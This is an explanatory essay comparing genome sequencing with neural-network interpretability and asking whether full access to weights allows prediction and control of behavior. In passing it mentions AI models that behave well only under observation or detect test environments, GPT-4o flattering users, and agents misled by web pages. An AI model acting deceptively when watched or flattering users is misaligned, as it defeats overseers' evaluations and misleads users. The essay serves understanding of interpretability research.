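# Can complete access to a model's internals give predictive control of its behavior? The comparison with genomics

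## Genomes, model weights and the hope of control

A genome is the full sequence of an organism's DNA. The human genome has about three billion chemical letters, and cells use it to build and run the body. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process sets. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, are neural networks. Sequencing machines can now read a genome from end to end, and a developer who has a model's weights can print every one of them.

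Biologists have had most of the human genome sequence for over two decades and still cannot control most traits. AI developers have had full access to their own models' internals from the start, and many of them hope that studying those internals will let them predict and adjust what the models do. Biologists have been working with genomes for longer, and AI developers may be able to learn from their experience.

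*Complete access* means being able to read every part of a system's stored description (a genome's sequence or a model's weights) and, for a model, every number it computes as it runs. Anyone who runs a model with public weights on their own machine has complete access to it. *Predictive control* means being able to forecast what a system will do in untested conditions, and to change one behavior by a chosen amount without disturbing others. A household thermostat offers something close to this, since turning the dial from 18 to 20 degrees warms the room by two degrees without affecting the lights.

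### From DNA to a trait

Genes are stretches of DNA that hold the instructions for proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. Humans have around 20,000 genes, which take up barely 2% of the genome, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI*. The first step in making a protein is for an enzyme to copy the gene, letter by letter, into messenger RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The cell cuts some segments out of the copy and joins the rest. A molecular machine called a ribosome then reads the edited copy and builds the protein.

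Blood sugar level, for example, is a trait several steps removed from the DNA. Cells in the pancreas make insulin from the insulin gene and release it into the blood. When insulin reaches a muscle cell, it binds to a receptor on the surface and sets off a chain of reactions that makes the cell take in more sugar. Meals and exercise also affect blood sugar.

Muscle and skin cells carry the same genome but differ because they switch on different genes. Much of this switching depends on stretches of DNA outside the genes, called enhancers, where proteins gather to start copying a gene into RNA. There are hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions, and biologists have not yet located them all. One enhancer may influence several genes. So a person can have the whole sequence and still not know most of how cells use it.

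### What people expected of the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to produce the first human genome sequence, ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost roughly $3 billion. Its April 2003 version covered 92% of the genome, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's fact sheet *Human Genome Project*. A later consortium announced the first complete sequence on 31 March 2022.

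The project's advocates did not think the sequence would be enough. While the project was still a proposal, the biologist Walter Gilbert wrote in *Two Cheers for Human Gene Sequencing* that the letters alone would not reveal what the genes were or how they functioned. The larger aim was to predict a protein's structure, and ultimately its function, from the DNA, so that biologists could interpret sequences "without further experimentation". Gilbert thought this might take several decades.

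More specific promises came as the sequence neared completion. Francis Collins, the institute's director, described a medical visit in 2010 in a May 1999 lecture. In Collins (1999), *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, a 23-year-old called John takes 15 genetic tests and learns that his lifetime risk is 70% for coronary artery disease, 40% for lung cancer and 23% for colon cancer. His doctor then prescribes drugs, chosen to suit his DNA, that bring his heart risk back to normal. Collins also warned in the lecture that common diseases come from environment, lifestyle and "the small effects of many genes", and that separating these remained a formidable task.

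That December, Collins and Jegalian (1999) went further in *Genomics and the Future*. They expected that by 2050 biologists would have a computer model of a cell that accurately predicted the consequences of any stimulus. They also expected gene therapy to be a common treatment for at least a small set of conditions by 2010 to 2020, and drugs for illnesses like diabetes to hit their molecular targets without significant side effects within 20 years. Together, these forecasts come close to a claim of predictive control over the body.

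The broadest promises came from the White House and had no dates. On 26 June 2000, the public project and a private competitor, Celera Genomics, announced their first surveys of the genome. President Clinton said that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases" (*Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England*, 2000). Craig Venter, Celera's president, saw at least the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero within the lifetimes of those present. He also said that human physiology depends on seemingly infinite interactions among genes and environment, which is in some tension with that hope.

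Some of these predictions came true. Neural networks now predict the structures of many proteins from their sequences, well ahead of the 2050 date that Collins and Jegalian gave, and gene therapies have cured some patients with single-gene diseases. By November 2025, the GWAS Catalog, a public database, listed more than one million statistical links between places in the genome and traits. Working out what these links mean has proved much harder. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Next Steps for Functional Genomics* (2020), the biologist Aviv Regev described the problem as getting from some 100,000 disease-linked variants to their effects in cells, then tissues, then organs, then whole people. No list of traits to choose from ever appeared, and nobody can write a chosen height, a chosen temperament and a low risk of diabetes into a genome.

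Assessments of the promises differ, partly because they measure different things. Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, reviewed six predictions for 2010 and judged that all had come true, with caveats. But those predictions mostly concerned what would be available, such as predictive tests for a dozen conditions. Collins was blunter about how well such tests worked, calling the ability to make meaningful predictions "still quite limited". Joyner and Paneth (2019), in *Precision medicine’s rosy predictions haven’t come true*, assessed the predictions in the 1999 lecture and concluded that they had not come to pass. Both assessments can be right, because a test can be on sale even if it is little use for predicting John's heart disease.

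### Type 2 diabetes and the terms of genetics

Early estimates of how many genes contribute to diabetes were far too low. Soon after the draft genome sequence, *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* (Collins, McKusick and Jegalian) reported that researchers expected five to ten genes, perhaps more, to play a part. *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity in type 2 diabetes pathophysiology* (Suzuki, Hatzikotoulas and colleagues, 2024), which Collins co-authored, compared 428,452 people who had type 2 diabetes with about 2.1 million who did not, and found 1,289 separate signals at 611 locations in the genome. Signals are not the same as genes, so the counts are not directly comparable, but that difference cannot explain so wide a gap.

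Each of those signals points to a *variant*, a place in the genome where individuals differ. For example, some people carry an A at a position where others carry a G. Type 2 diabetes is a *polygenic trait*, one shaped by many variants that each have a small effect. Most of the variants at the locations that Suzuki and colleagues were the first to report shift the odds of the disease by less than 5%. Sickle cell disease, by contrast, results from changes in a single gene. The broader term *distributed causation* covers any outcome that depends on very many components, each contributing little. It can apply to a network's output as well as to a disease.

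*Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. One estimate for type 2 diabetes is 69% among people aged 35 to 60. This figure describes a population in its particular circumstances, not how much of any one patient's illness is caused by genes. If everyone ate the same food and got the same exercise, it would probably rise, because less of the remaining variation would come from the environment.

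A *polygenic score* turns the variants into a forecast by adding up their estimated effects. People carry two copies of most of the genome, so for each variant the count of risk versions is 0, 1 or 2:

score = (effect of variant 1 × copies) + (effect of variant 2 × copies) + …

Suppose three variants have effects of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 on the logarithm of the odds, and a person carries 2, 0 and 1 copies. Their score is 0.08 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.10, so their odds are about a tenth higher than those of someone with no risk versions. A real score is calculated the same way but may have thousands of terms or more.

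*Pleiotropy* means that one gene or variant affects several traits, which matters for anyone who wants to change just one of them. In a group of 45 of the diabetes signals, the versions that raise diabetes risk are associated with less body fat. If those links are causal, swapping in the lower-risk versions would reduce the risk of diabetes but increase body fat.

### The hope for interpretability

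Interpretability is the attempt to understand what happens inside a trained network. The best-known statement of what it might deliver is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Amodei writes that developers set the conditions for training but cannot predict the mechanisms that emerge, much as a gardener can choose the plant, the water and the trellis but not the exact shape of the growth. His goal is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would have a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. Developers would scan the model, treat the problems with further training and scan it again. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years, and gave Anthropic the nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems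 by 2027.

Amodei's comparison to an MRI is more modest than Clinton's promise, because an MRI is a diagnostic tool. Elsewhere in the essay he is more ambitious, suggesting for instance that looking inside a model might let developers systematically block every jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards). He also acknowledges that even if researchers knew every concept and mechanism in a model, they would still have to work out how to use that knowledge to reduce risk. Geneticists with a million associations face a similar problem.

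In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as more precise control. They point out that researchers have a level of access to these systems that biologists cannot match, which is one of several reasons the two cases may differ. They also think the field still has a long way to go.

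### From weights to text

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The numbers pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, small units called neurons multiply the incoming numbers by weights, add up the results and apply a simple rule, such as replacing anything negative with zero. Other components carry information from one token to another. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

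The *weights* are the numbers that training has fixed, and the *activations* are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. For example, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.2 that receives the inputs 1 and 2 has an activation of 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1. Other inputs would produce a different activation with the same weights.

A single activation rarely means anything a person would recognize. Researchers look instead for *features*, which are properties of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, often as directions in the space of activations. Amodei mentions the example of "genres of music that express discontent". Most individual neurons respond to many unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

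A toy case shows how this can work. Two neurons are the two axes of a flat sheet, and three features, A, B and C, are arrows of length 1 from the center, 120 degrees apart. The neurons' activations set a point on the sheet, and each feature's reading is how far that point lies along its arrow. When only A is active, A reads 1 and the other two read −0.5, so replacing negatives with zero gives exactly the right answer. When A and B are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. So two neurons can represent three features if the features seldom occur together.

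Researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* to undo the overlap. This is a second network, trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Anthropic used the method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, in which case those features cover at most about 3% of them. Complete access to a model's numbers has therefore not yet given researchers a complete list of what the numbers represent.

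Features can feed into one another. A *circuit* is a set of connected components said to carry out one piece of a model's computation. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Claude model activated a feature for Dallas, which triggered one for Texas, which together with "capital" led to "Austin". A researcher can check such an account by *ablation*, removing or silencing a component to see what changes. If the model relies on the Texas feature, setting it to zero should make "Austin" less likely. In *steering*, the researcher changes the model's behavior by adding a vector (a list of numbers that specifies a direction) to its activations while it runs. Anthropic did something similar when it amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to create "Golden Gate Claude", which brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

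### Three tests of predictive control

Predictive control combines three abilities, and a method may have one of them and lack the others. Each needs its own test.

The forecasting test is whether someone who has studied the genome or the network can predict what the system will do in conditions that played no part in making the forecast. John's risk figures were meant to be such forecasts, and a working MRI for AI would supply them for models. A fair test also compares these forecasts with ones made without looking inside the system. John's doctor already knew that his father had died at 48 and that heart attacks ran in that side of the family, so the DNA tests had to improve on the family history to be worth taking. For a model, the simpler alternative is to try many prompts and watch the replies. Amodei argues that this fails where it matters most, because a deceptive model may behave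 well under observation.

An intervention passes the dose test if it changes the chosen behavior by the chosen amount. Suppose a model refuses 20% of a set of harmless requests and its developer wants to lower that to 5%. An edit that lowers the rate to 5% passes. An edit that lowers it only to 12% fails, even though the change is in the right direction, and so does an edit that stops the model from refusing anything. In medicine, the same test distinguishes a drug that lowers blood sugar to a target from one that lowers it by an unknown amount, which could be dangerous.

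An intervention passes the side-effect test if everything else stays the same. Golden Gate Claude clearly fails, because the change affected conversations that had nothing to do with bridges. The 45 diabetes signals suggest a failure that is harder to see, because a doctor who measured only blood sugar would miss the added fat. Researchers cannot measure every other behavior or trait, so a pass covers only the ones they checked.

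## How far a genome and a trained network are alike

The argument from genomics is that because reading whole genomes has not given biologists predictive control over traits, reading every weight of a trained network may, by analogy, not give developers predictive control over its behavior. This argument works only if networks share the features of genomes that make traits hard to predict and hard to change.

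### Shared origins

Nobody designed a genome or a trained network part by part. Genomes evolve through mutations, which are random changes in DNA, and selection, in which organisms that leave more offspring pass on more of their DNA. A network's training begins with random weights. A program measures the network's error on some examples, called the loss, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This procedure, gradient descent, uses the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss would change if each weight alone moved a little. After enough of these steps the network works, though no engineer decided what any single weight would do. Amodei credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the saying that such systems are grown more than they are built.

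Mutation is random and gradient descent is not, so they look like different kinds of search. In their simplest forms they are closely related, as Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. In their scheme, a program adds a small random number to every weight and compares the loss before and after. If the loss has not risen, the program keeps the change. If it has risen by ΔU, the program keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how harsh the selection is. Harmful changes survive less often than helpful ones, so the weights drift toward lower loss, and they drift faster where the slope is steeper. For small mutations with a typical size of σ, the drift is

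average change in a weight = −(βσ²/2) × (slope of the loss for that weight)

This is gradient descent, with random noise in any single run. The proof covers only one network mutating alone. More complicated evolutionary schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent, and natural evolution, with its large populations and sexual reproduction, is more complicated. People in other fields still find the likeness persuasive. The linguists van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro argue in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* that training a language model is better described as very fast evolution in an environment of text than as learning. Frank (2025) makes the reverse comparison in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, treating natural selection as a trial-and-error learning process that designs biological circuits.

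Evolution and training both keep whatever works, which can leave a mess behind. The human genome has accumulated DNA from parasitic viruses, and cells need extra layers of regulation to control it. The genome biologist Wendy Bickmore told Quanta Magazine that she wouldn't have designed it this way. Trained networks may carry leftovers too. Naomi Saphra, who studies how models change during training, said in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025) that structures in a language model can look important but be vestigial. Saphra's remedy is to study the training process, as biologists study an organism's evolutionary history.

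Both systems also reuse parts. A transcription factor, a protein that binds to DNA and helps control the copying of genes, may activate a gene in one type of cell and suppress it in another. A neuron in a language model often has several functions that seem unrelated. This reuse matters for the side-effect test because changing a part for one purpose changes it for all the others.

Different sequences or weights can also produce the same result. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020), a review of how sequences map to outcomes, describes models in which many sequences give the same molecular structure, and some structures have many orders of magnitude more sequences than others. Similarly, swapping two neurons in a network layer, along with all their connections, changes the file of weights but not the output. So a difference between two genomes or two networks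 does not necessarily affect behavior. Manrubia and colleagues regard predicting whole organisms from their sequences as an open question.

### Two opposite lessons from biology

Olah (2021), in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, lists about ten parallels. One pairs pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits, with neurons that do several unrelated things. Another is convergent evolution. Dolphins and bats evolved echolocation independently, and networks trained separately often end up with the same features and circuits. A third concerns how genes switch one another on and off. Biologists have found small wiring patterns that recur in gene regulation, such as a "toggle switch" in which two genes suppress each other so that only one stays active. Olah points to the same pattern in an image-recognition network's circuit for dogs' heads facing different ways. Recognizing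 one such pattern can make circuits in the early layers of an image network up to 50 times simpler to describe. But the standard methods for finding these patterns rely on most parts being unconnected, and in an ordinary network they aren't.

The parallels in Olah's note don't match networks to biology in a consistent way. Weights correspond to DNA in one parallel and neurons to genes in another, while features are sometimes genes and sometimes species competing in an ecosystem. The parallels are useful for suggesting experiments, but they cannot support a forecast that networks will turn out as genomes did. Olah would probably agree, since he called the note speculative and warned that he might not stand by it after more thought.

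Olah concludes from biology that researchers should look more closely at the details inside networks. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reach nearly the opposite conclusion in their May 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that a large network is a complex system, with countless weak, nonlinear connections among huge numbers of components, and that such systems have properties that no small group of components has. Scientists usually begin studying a complex system with its large-scale behavior. Meteorologists do not track every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of individual neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to work from the top down in the same way. They also review five lines of interpretability research from the previous decade and judge that none has held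 up over time.

The essay takes its examples from weather, psychology and biology in general. It does not discuss genomics, so it is not evidence that genomics in particular is a guide to how interpretability will turn out. Its biological example, understanding an animal by starting from subatomic particles, is also an easy one because nobody tries to do that. Plenty of biologists do start from genes, which worked very well for sickle cell disease but has worked much less well for type 2 diabetes, with its 1,289 genetic signals. The complex-systems argument gives a good reason to expect that some levels of detail are too fine, but it gives no way to tell which level is right.

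The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, because it is about the size of the pieces that researchers should study. Hendrycks and Hiscott favor representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and then amplify or suppress them. This takes as much access to a model's internals as Olah's approach does.

### Which part of a network corresponds to a genome

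The most obvious counterpart to a genome is a network's weights. A body's cells carry nearly identical copies of one genome, and every conversation with a given version of a chatbot can run on the same weights. Neither the genome nor the weights normally change while the system is working, but the activity does. Muscle and skin cells use the same DNA differently, and a model produces different activations for a recipe than for a tax question. In this comparison, a living cell corresponds to a model in the middle of a run, with its weights, its activations and the text it has processed so far.

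In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) instead treat the genome as more like the code a programmer writes before training, which sets out the network's architecture and learning rule. They treat the trained weights as more like an adult's brain. Adults know what balloons are made of, who tends to hold them and that a famous song mentions them, but nobody is born knowing this. The genome sets up a brain that can learn such facts, but it does not contain them.

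An advanced model's weights are much larger than a human genome. The genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, at two bits per letter. Hendrycks and Hiscott put the weights of an advanced model in the terabytes, and one terabyte is 8 trillion bits, over 1,300 times as much. The weights are larger partly because a good part of what they hold was absorbed from training data. So for something like temperament, a model's weights correspond to a person's genome plus their upbringing, and a developer who can read them has much more to go on than a geneticist with a sequence.

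Lillicrap and Kording had every weight in a network and could compute anything they liked, but they still could not explain how it tells a cat from a dog. They suspected that no short explanation exists. They thought that knowing a network's architecture, learning rule and training objective is more useful for altering it than knowing its finished weights.

A third comparison uses networks to explain genomes, rather than the reverse. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to the middle of an autoencoder. Unlike the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to find features, this kind has a narrow middle. Its encoder compresses a picture of a horse into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns the list back into a picture. Given new numbers, the decoder produces a picture of a different horse. Mitchell and Cheney suggest that DNA is the short list, evolution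 did the encoding, and the growth of the embryo is the decoding. They reject the old comparison to a blueprint because no region of DNA corresponds to a region of the body.

They borrow an image from the biologist Conrad Waddington, who in 1957 drew development as a ball rolling down a canvas landscape of hills and valleys. Ropes run from the underside of the canvas to pegs in the ground, which represent genes. Many genes pull on any one spot (polygenicity), and each gene pulls on many spots (pleiotropy). It might therefore seem impossible to reshape one valley without disturbing the rest.

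Mitchell and Cheney think this is too pessimistic, because the side effects of different variants can cancel out. Suppose one variant adds a unit to a cow's milk yield and a unit to its body size, while another adds a unit of milk but subtracts a unit of size. A breeder who selects for both gets two more units of milk and no change in size. Mitchell and Cheney say that breeders can shift one trait this way without changing the averages of the others, much as some image models let a user change a face's age without changing its expression. If they are right, distributed causation does not rule out passing the side-effect test, though the right combinations have to exist and someone has to find them.

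They also acknowledge that the comparison has limits. An embryo builds its decoder as it develops, producing new types of cells that read the DNA in new ways, while an autoencoder's decoder is complete before it generates any output. They offer a way of thinking about genomes but do not test whether it can predict any trait.

The first matching is the most useful for questions of control because it pairs the things that people can read and edit. Lillicrap and Kording's version shows that the two are unequal.

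### What a DNA sequence leaves out

Some sceptics hold that the best models will always be impossible to interpret. Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". He argues that they should therefore be easier to understand than biological systems, and that biologists do not seem daunted. Biologists' confidence proves little, since people can work confidently on a problem for decades without solving it. We did design and build the architecture and the training program, but hardly the weights. His stronger point is that the systems are closed and deterministic.

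A program picks each token from a language model's probabilities using numbers that look random but are all determined by a starting number, the seed. A developer therefore needs only the weights, the input and the seed to reproduce the output, as long as the software and hardware do the arithmetic in the same order. A different order can cause tiny rounding differences, which can change the token picked when the choice is close.

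A genome is very different from a trained network. Someone's full sequence isn't enough to tell a biologist whether a particular skin cell is now copying a particular gene into RNA. The copying depends on enhancers, most of which respond only to a combination of transcription factors, so the biologist also has to know which of these proteins the cell contains. The cell made them from other genes, whose activity depended on yet more transcription factors.

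The enhancer may also lie millions of letters away from its gene, with other genes in between. A protein motor called cohesin can bring the two close together by pulling the DNA into a loop. These loops form and vanish quickly, and Bickmore says they differ from one cell to the next, so even two skin cells with identical DNA never behave in exactly the same way.

Gene activity also depends on how DNA is packaged. DNA winds around proteins to form chromatin, and where the chromatin is dense, transcription factors can hardly reach the genes. Chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging affect this density. Cells copy the marks when they divide, so the marks preserve some of the cell's history. Even when a cell copies a gene into RNA, small RNA molecules may destroy the copy before it is used to make a protein. The DNA sequence contains instructions for all this machinery but does not record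 its current state.

Even at the start of life, an organism's genome alone does not determine how it will develop. Mitchell and Cheney point out that a fertilized egg already has packaged chromosomes and a stock of proteins, which the parents' genomes helped to determine. The surroundings also affect development. In some reptiles, temperature determines an animal's sex, and in many ant species the same genome can produce a worker or a queen. Genetically identical animals still vary when researchers raise them in effectively identical conditions.

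Forecasts from a sequence can therefore fail because the forecaster lacks information or because they cannot work out what follows from it. Someone who has a model's weights, input and seed faces only the second problem, so the record of genomics probably makes the outlook for networks seem worse than it is. It is hard to tell by how much. The 69% heritability estimate for type 2 diabetes suggests that many of the relevant differences between people lie in their DNA. If so, missing information cannot be the only reason these forecasts fail. And even someone who knows every line of a program may have to run it to find out what it does.

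### Experiments and gradients

Researchers can also experiment on networks in ways that no biologist could experiment on a person. Olah (2021), in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, describes recording how every neuron in a network responds to millions of images, without any noise. A researcher who forgets to record something can do it the next day, because the neurons haven't changed. Researchers can also easily silence a neuron or edit a connection. Groups in different places can study the same network and build on one another's results. For example, Olah and his collaborators all know neuron 447 in one layer of a network called InceptionV1 as a car detector.

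Olah makes the comparison with neuroscience, and some of these advantages are smaller in a comparison with genomics. Geneticists already have the full sequence and can work with inbred mice or cells grown in a dish. But they cannot rerun a human life with one letter of the genome changed, whereas a developer can rerun a model with one weight changed, on the same input and with the same seed, and attribute the whole difference in output to that weight.

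Gradients can predict the effect of a small weight change without rerunning the network. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5 and −0.2 and inputs 1 and 2, so its activation is 0.1. The slope for each weight is its input, so the second weight has a slope of 2. Raising that weight by 0.01, from −0.2 to −0.19, raises the activation by 0.02. In a full network, a program starts at the output and works backward through the layers, multiplying slopes. One pass gives the slope for every weight and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs, whereas testing a billion weights one at a time would take a billion runs.

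A gradient gives the direct effect of a cause on an outcome, and genetics has nothing like it. Suzuki and colleagues needed about 2.5 million people to estimate the small effects of genetic variants on diabetes, and they still found only associations. But a gradient holds only for one input and for very small changes. It may give badly wrong predictions of what happens when a researcher removes a whole component or changes thousands of weights at once.

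Potts argues that interpretability has already helped developers build better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to improvements in another type of language model. He is less positive about safety, where he thinks most gains as of August 2025 had come from testing models' behavior, adjusting their training and building robust software around them. He cites OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem in the model's replies, and its developers fixed it by changing its training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

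### Where biologists have the advantage

Biologists started with a better idea of what to look for in a genome than researchers have for a trained network. A gene for a protein occupies a definite stretch of DNA, and the code that relates its letters to the protein's building blocks has been known since the 1960s. Researchers who study networks still disagree about whether neurons are the right units, and the usual alternative, the feature, is hard to define. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares features to cells but cautions that cells are well defined, while the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for Anthropic's interpretability research, makes a similar point about software. Most bytes of memory in an ordinary program represent a single thing, partly because programmers find that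 convenient, whereas researchers have to work out how to divide a network's activations into pieces that make sense.

Biologists' advantage in knowing their units covers only the genes themselves. They have not yet located all the enhancers, so they still lack a complete list of the units that regulate genes, and this regulation strongly affects traits.

The human genome also changes so slowly that a variant studied in 2005 is still in the same place and usually still does the same thing, but developers replace models within months. Lindsey and colleagues published their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku five months after its release, and had to train a substitute network of 30 million features for that one model. A successor with new weights has no feature in the same place, so researchers have to redo much of the labeling. The underlying difference, Mitchell and Cheney note, is that each new animal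 inherits a genome that evolution has already shaped, whereas a new model typically starts from random weights.

Inheritance also lets biologists carry results from one species to another. A mouse gene and its human counterpart often do similar jobs because both descend from a gene in a common ancestor. The Transmitter's *Reserve the term ‘model organism’ for biological systems* (2026) objects to calling artificial networks "model organisms" partly because the phrase disregards how much this shared history explains. Two networks from different companies may have no common ancestor. Olah has observed that the same features keep turning up in separate networks, which offers some hope that findings will carry over anyway, but researchers have to check this for each new model, and a recurring feature may not have the same effects.

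A model is closed only if someone knows its input, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory. But an agent, a model that takes many steps and uses tools such as a web browser, reads pages its developer has never seen, and each action affects what it reads next. The weights still determine what the agent does with each page, but the developer cannot list the pages in advance, and some of their authors may be trying to mislead the agent. People and animals also live in open-ended surroundings, but their bodies keep temperature, salt and blood sugar within narrow limits, so most of their cells face a much smaller range of conditions than a model that must respond to any text.

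## What theory says about prediction from full access

A developer who has a model's weights and an input can find the output by running the model. A prediction is useful only if it takes less work than that, or if it covers inputs that nobody has tried. Theorists disagree about whether reading the weights can provide either kind of prediction.

### Computational irreducibility

The outcome of some processes can be computed without simulating every step. If a bacterium and all its descendants divide once per generation, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, bacteria after 20 generations. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) uses this kind of example to compare ways of computing the answer. Adding the new bacteria one at a time takes over a million additions. Doubling the total each generation takes 20 steps, and repeated squaring takes five multiplications because it skips most of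 the generations.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram thinks that most complicated processes have no such shortcut. His standard examples are rows of black and white cells, in which a fixed rule sets the color of each cell from the three nearest cells in the row above. Under some rules the pattern soon repeats, so the millionth row is easy to predict. Under others, such as rule 110, the pattern never becomes that simple, and Wolfram thinks the only way to find the millionth row is to compute nearly all the rows before it. He calls such a process *computationally irreducible*. He writes in *A New Kind of Science* that someone who has all the information needed to predict a system may still face "an irreducible amount of computational work".

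*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on AI safety, applies this idea to advanced AI. It argues that brains, ecosystems and the interactions between genomes and their environments are irreducible, and that large neural networks acting in the world plausibly are too. If so, the most efficient way to predict what an AI agent will do in an environment is to run it there, and studying its circuits offers no shortcut. The essay treats gene editing as a relatively hopeful precedent because biologists have learned through trial and error to make some predictions from DNA alone, but it says even the edits they trust most will probably have unforeseen side effects. Its main cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain, which it says failed because brains are irreducible. That diagnosis is doubtful, because the critics it quotes objected that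 the project was premature and had sidelined scientists who study thought and behavior, and neither complaint depends on irreducibility.

Nobody has proved that trained networks are irreducible. Wolfram strongly suspects that most complex behavior in nature is, but Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that Wolfram gives no formal proof and never says exactly what would count as a shortcut. Tabatabaei Ghomi also argues that even if Wolfram is right, irreducibility rules out only perfect prediction. One exact version of the claim uses the halting problem. No single program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop, but a collection of programs could still give the right answer for many large classes of cases. Other versions rule out shortcuts only over very long times or at infinite precision, which scientists rarely need.

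Coarse forecasts are often possible when detailed ones are not. The temperature and pressure of a gas, for example, follow simple laws. The essay accepts this but argues that coarse forecasts are limited in scope. They are, but some would be very valuable. One commenter on the essay gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess. Someone who roughly understands how it works can't name its next move without running it, but can predict that it will win. The commenter also imagines researchers finding that a model computes whether it is still in a test environment, and that its behavior depends on the answer. They could then make an important forecast about that model without predicting any of the sentences it writes. Wolfram also allows for such cases, writing in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility" and that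 scientists concentrate on these.

In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball uses irreducibility to warn regulators against demanding perfect explanations of neural networks. He still expects engineers to make the networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable".

Irreducibility also concerns how much computation a single run takes, and a language model can reply to any one prompt in seconds or minutes. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts of just 20 tokens, which is too many to try. Wolfram's argument doesn't settle whether someone can learn a useful fact about all of them without trying each one.

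### Short explanations of large models

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott make a different argument, based on size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They think it unlikely that anyone could compress the weights into such an explanation, and that if someone could, the model was probably far bigger than it needed to be. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem ages ago.

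Simple counting supports part of this. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2^8,000 different kilobyte-long explanations, while there are 2^(8 trillion) possible terabyte model files. Almost none of those files can have a kilobyte-long explanation that determines everything the model does.

But a developer may want to know only one thing about a model, and the answer to a yes-or-no question takes one bit. Knowing that a model refuses requests because of one internal signal isn't enough to rebuild the model, so that short explanation doesn't imply that the model was wastefully large. Biologists can likewise explain sickle cell disease in a paragraph without explaining the rest of the body.

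Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual situations where no simple rule works, and these situations are often dangerous. If a model gives a million replies a day, a short explanation that correctly predicts 99.9% of them is still wrong about 1,000 a day, and those may be the dangerous ones.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, avoids the problem by not requiring explanations to be short. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a human. A program would read it and calculate, for instance, how often the model produces a catastrophic output. So the compression argument applies to human understanding of a whole model, but not to forecasts by a program that uses all of the weights.

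Small networks can also be hard to predict from their weights. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 weights that handles lists of two numbers, ARC's researchers calculated from the weights that it should make about one error in 13,000, which closely matches its measured error rate. They also more or less understand a network with 32 weights. The next one they studied closely has 432 weights, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do, but most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the researchers still can't calculate the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as they can measure it by testing.

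### The arithmetic of many small causes

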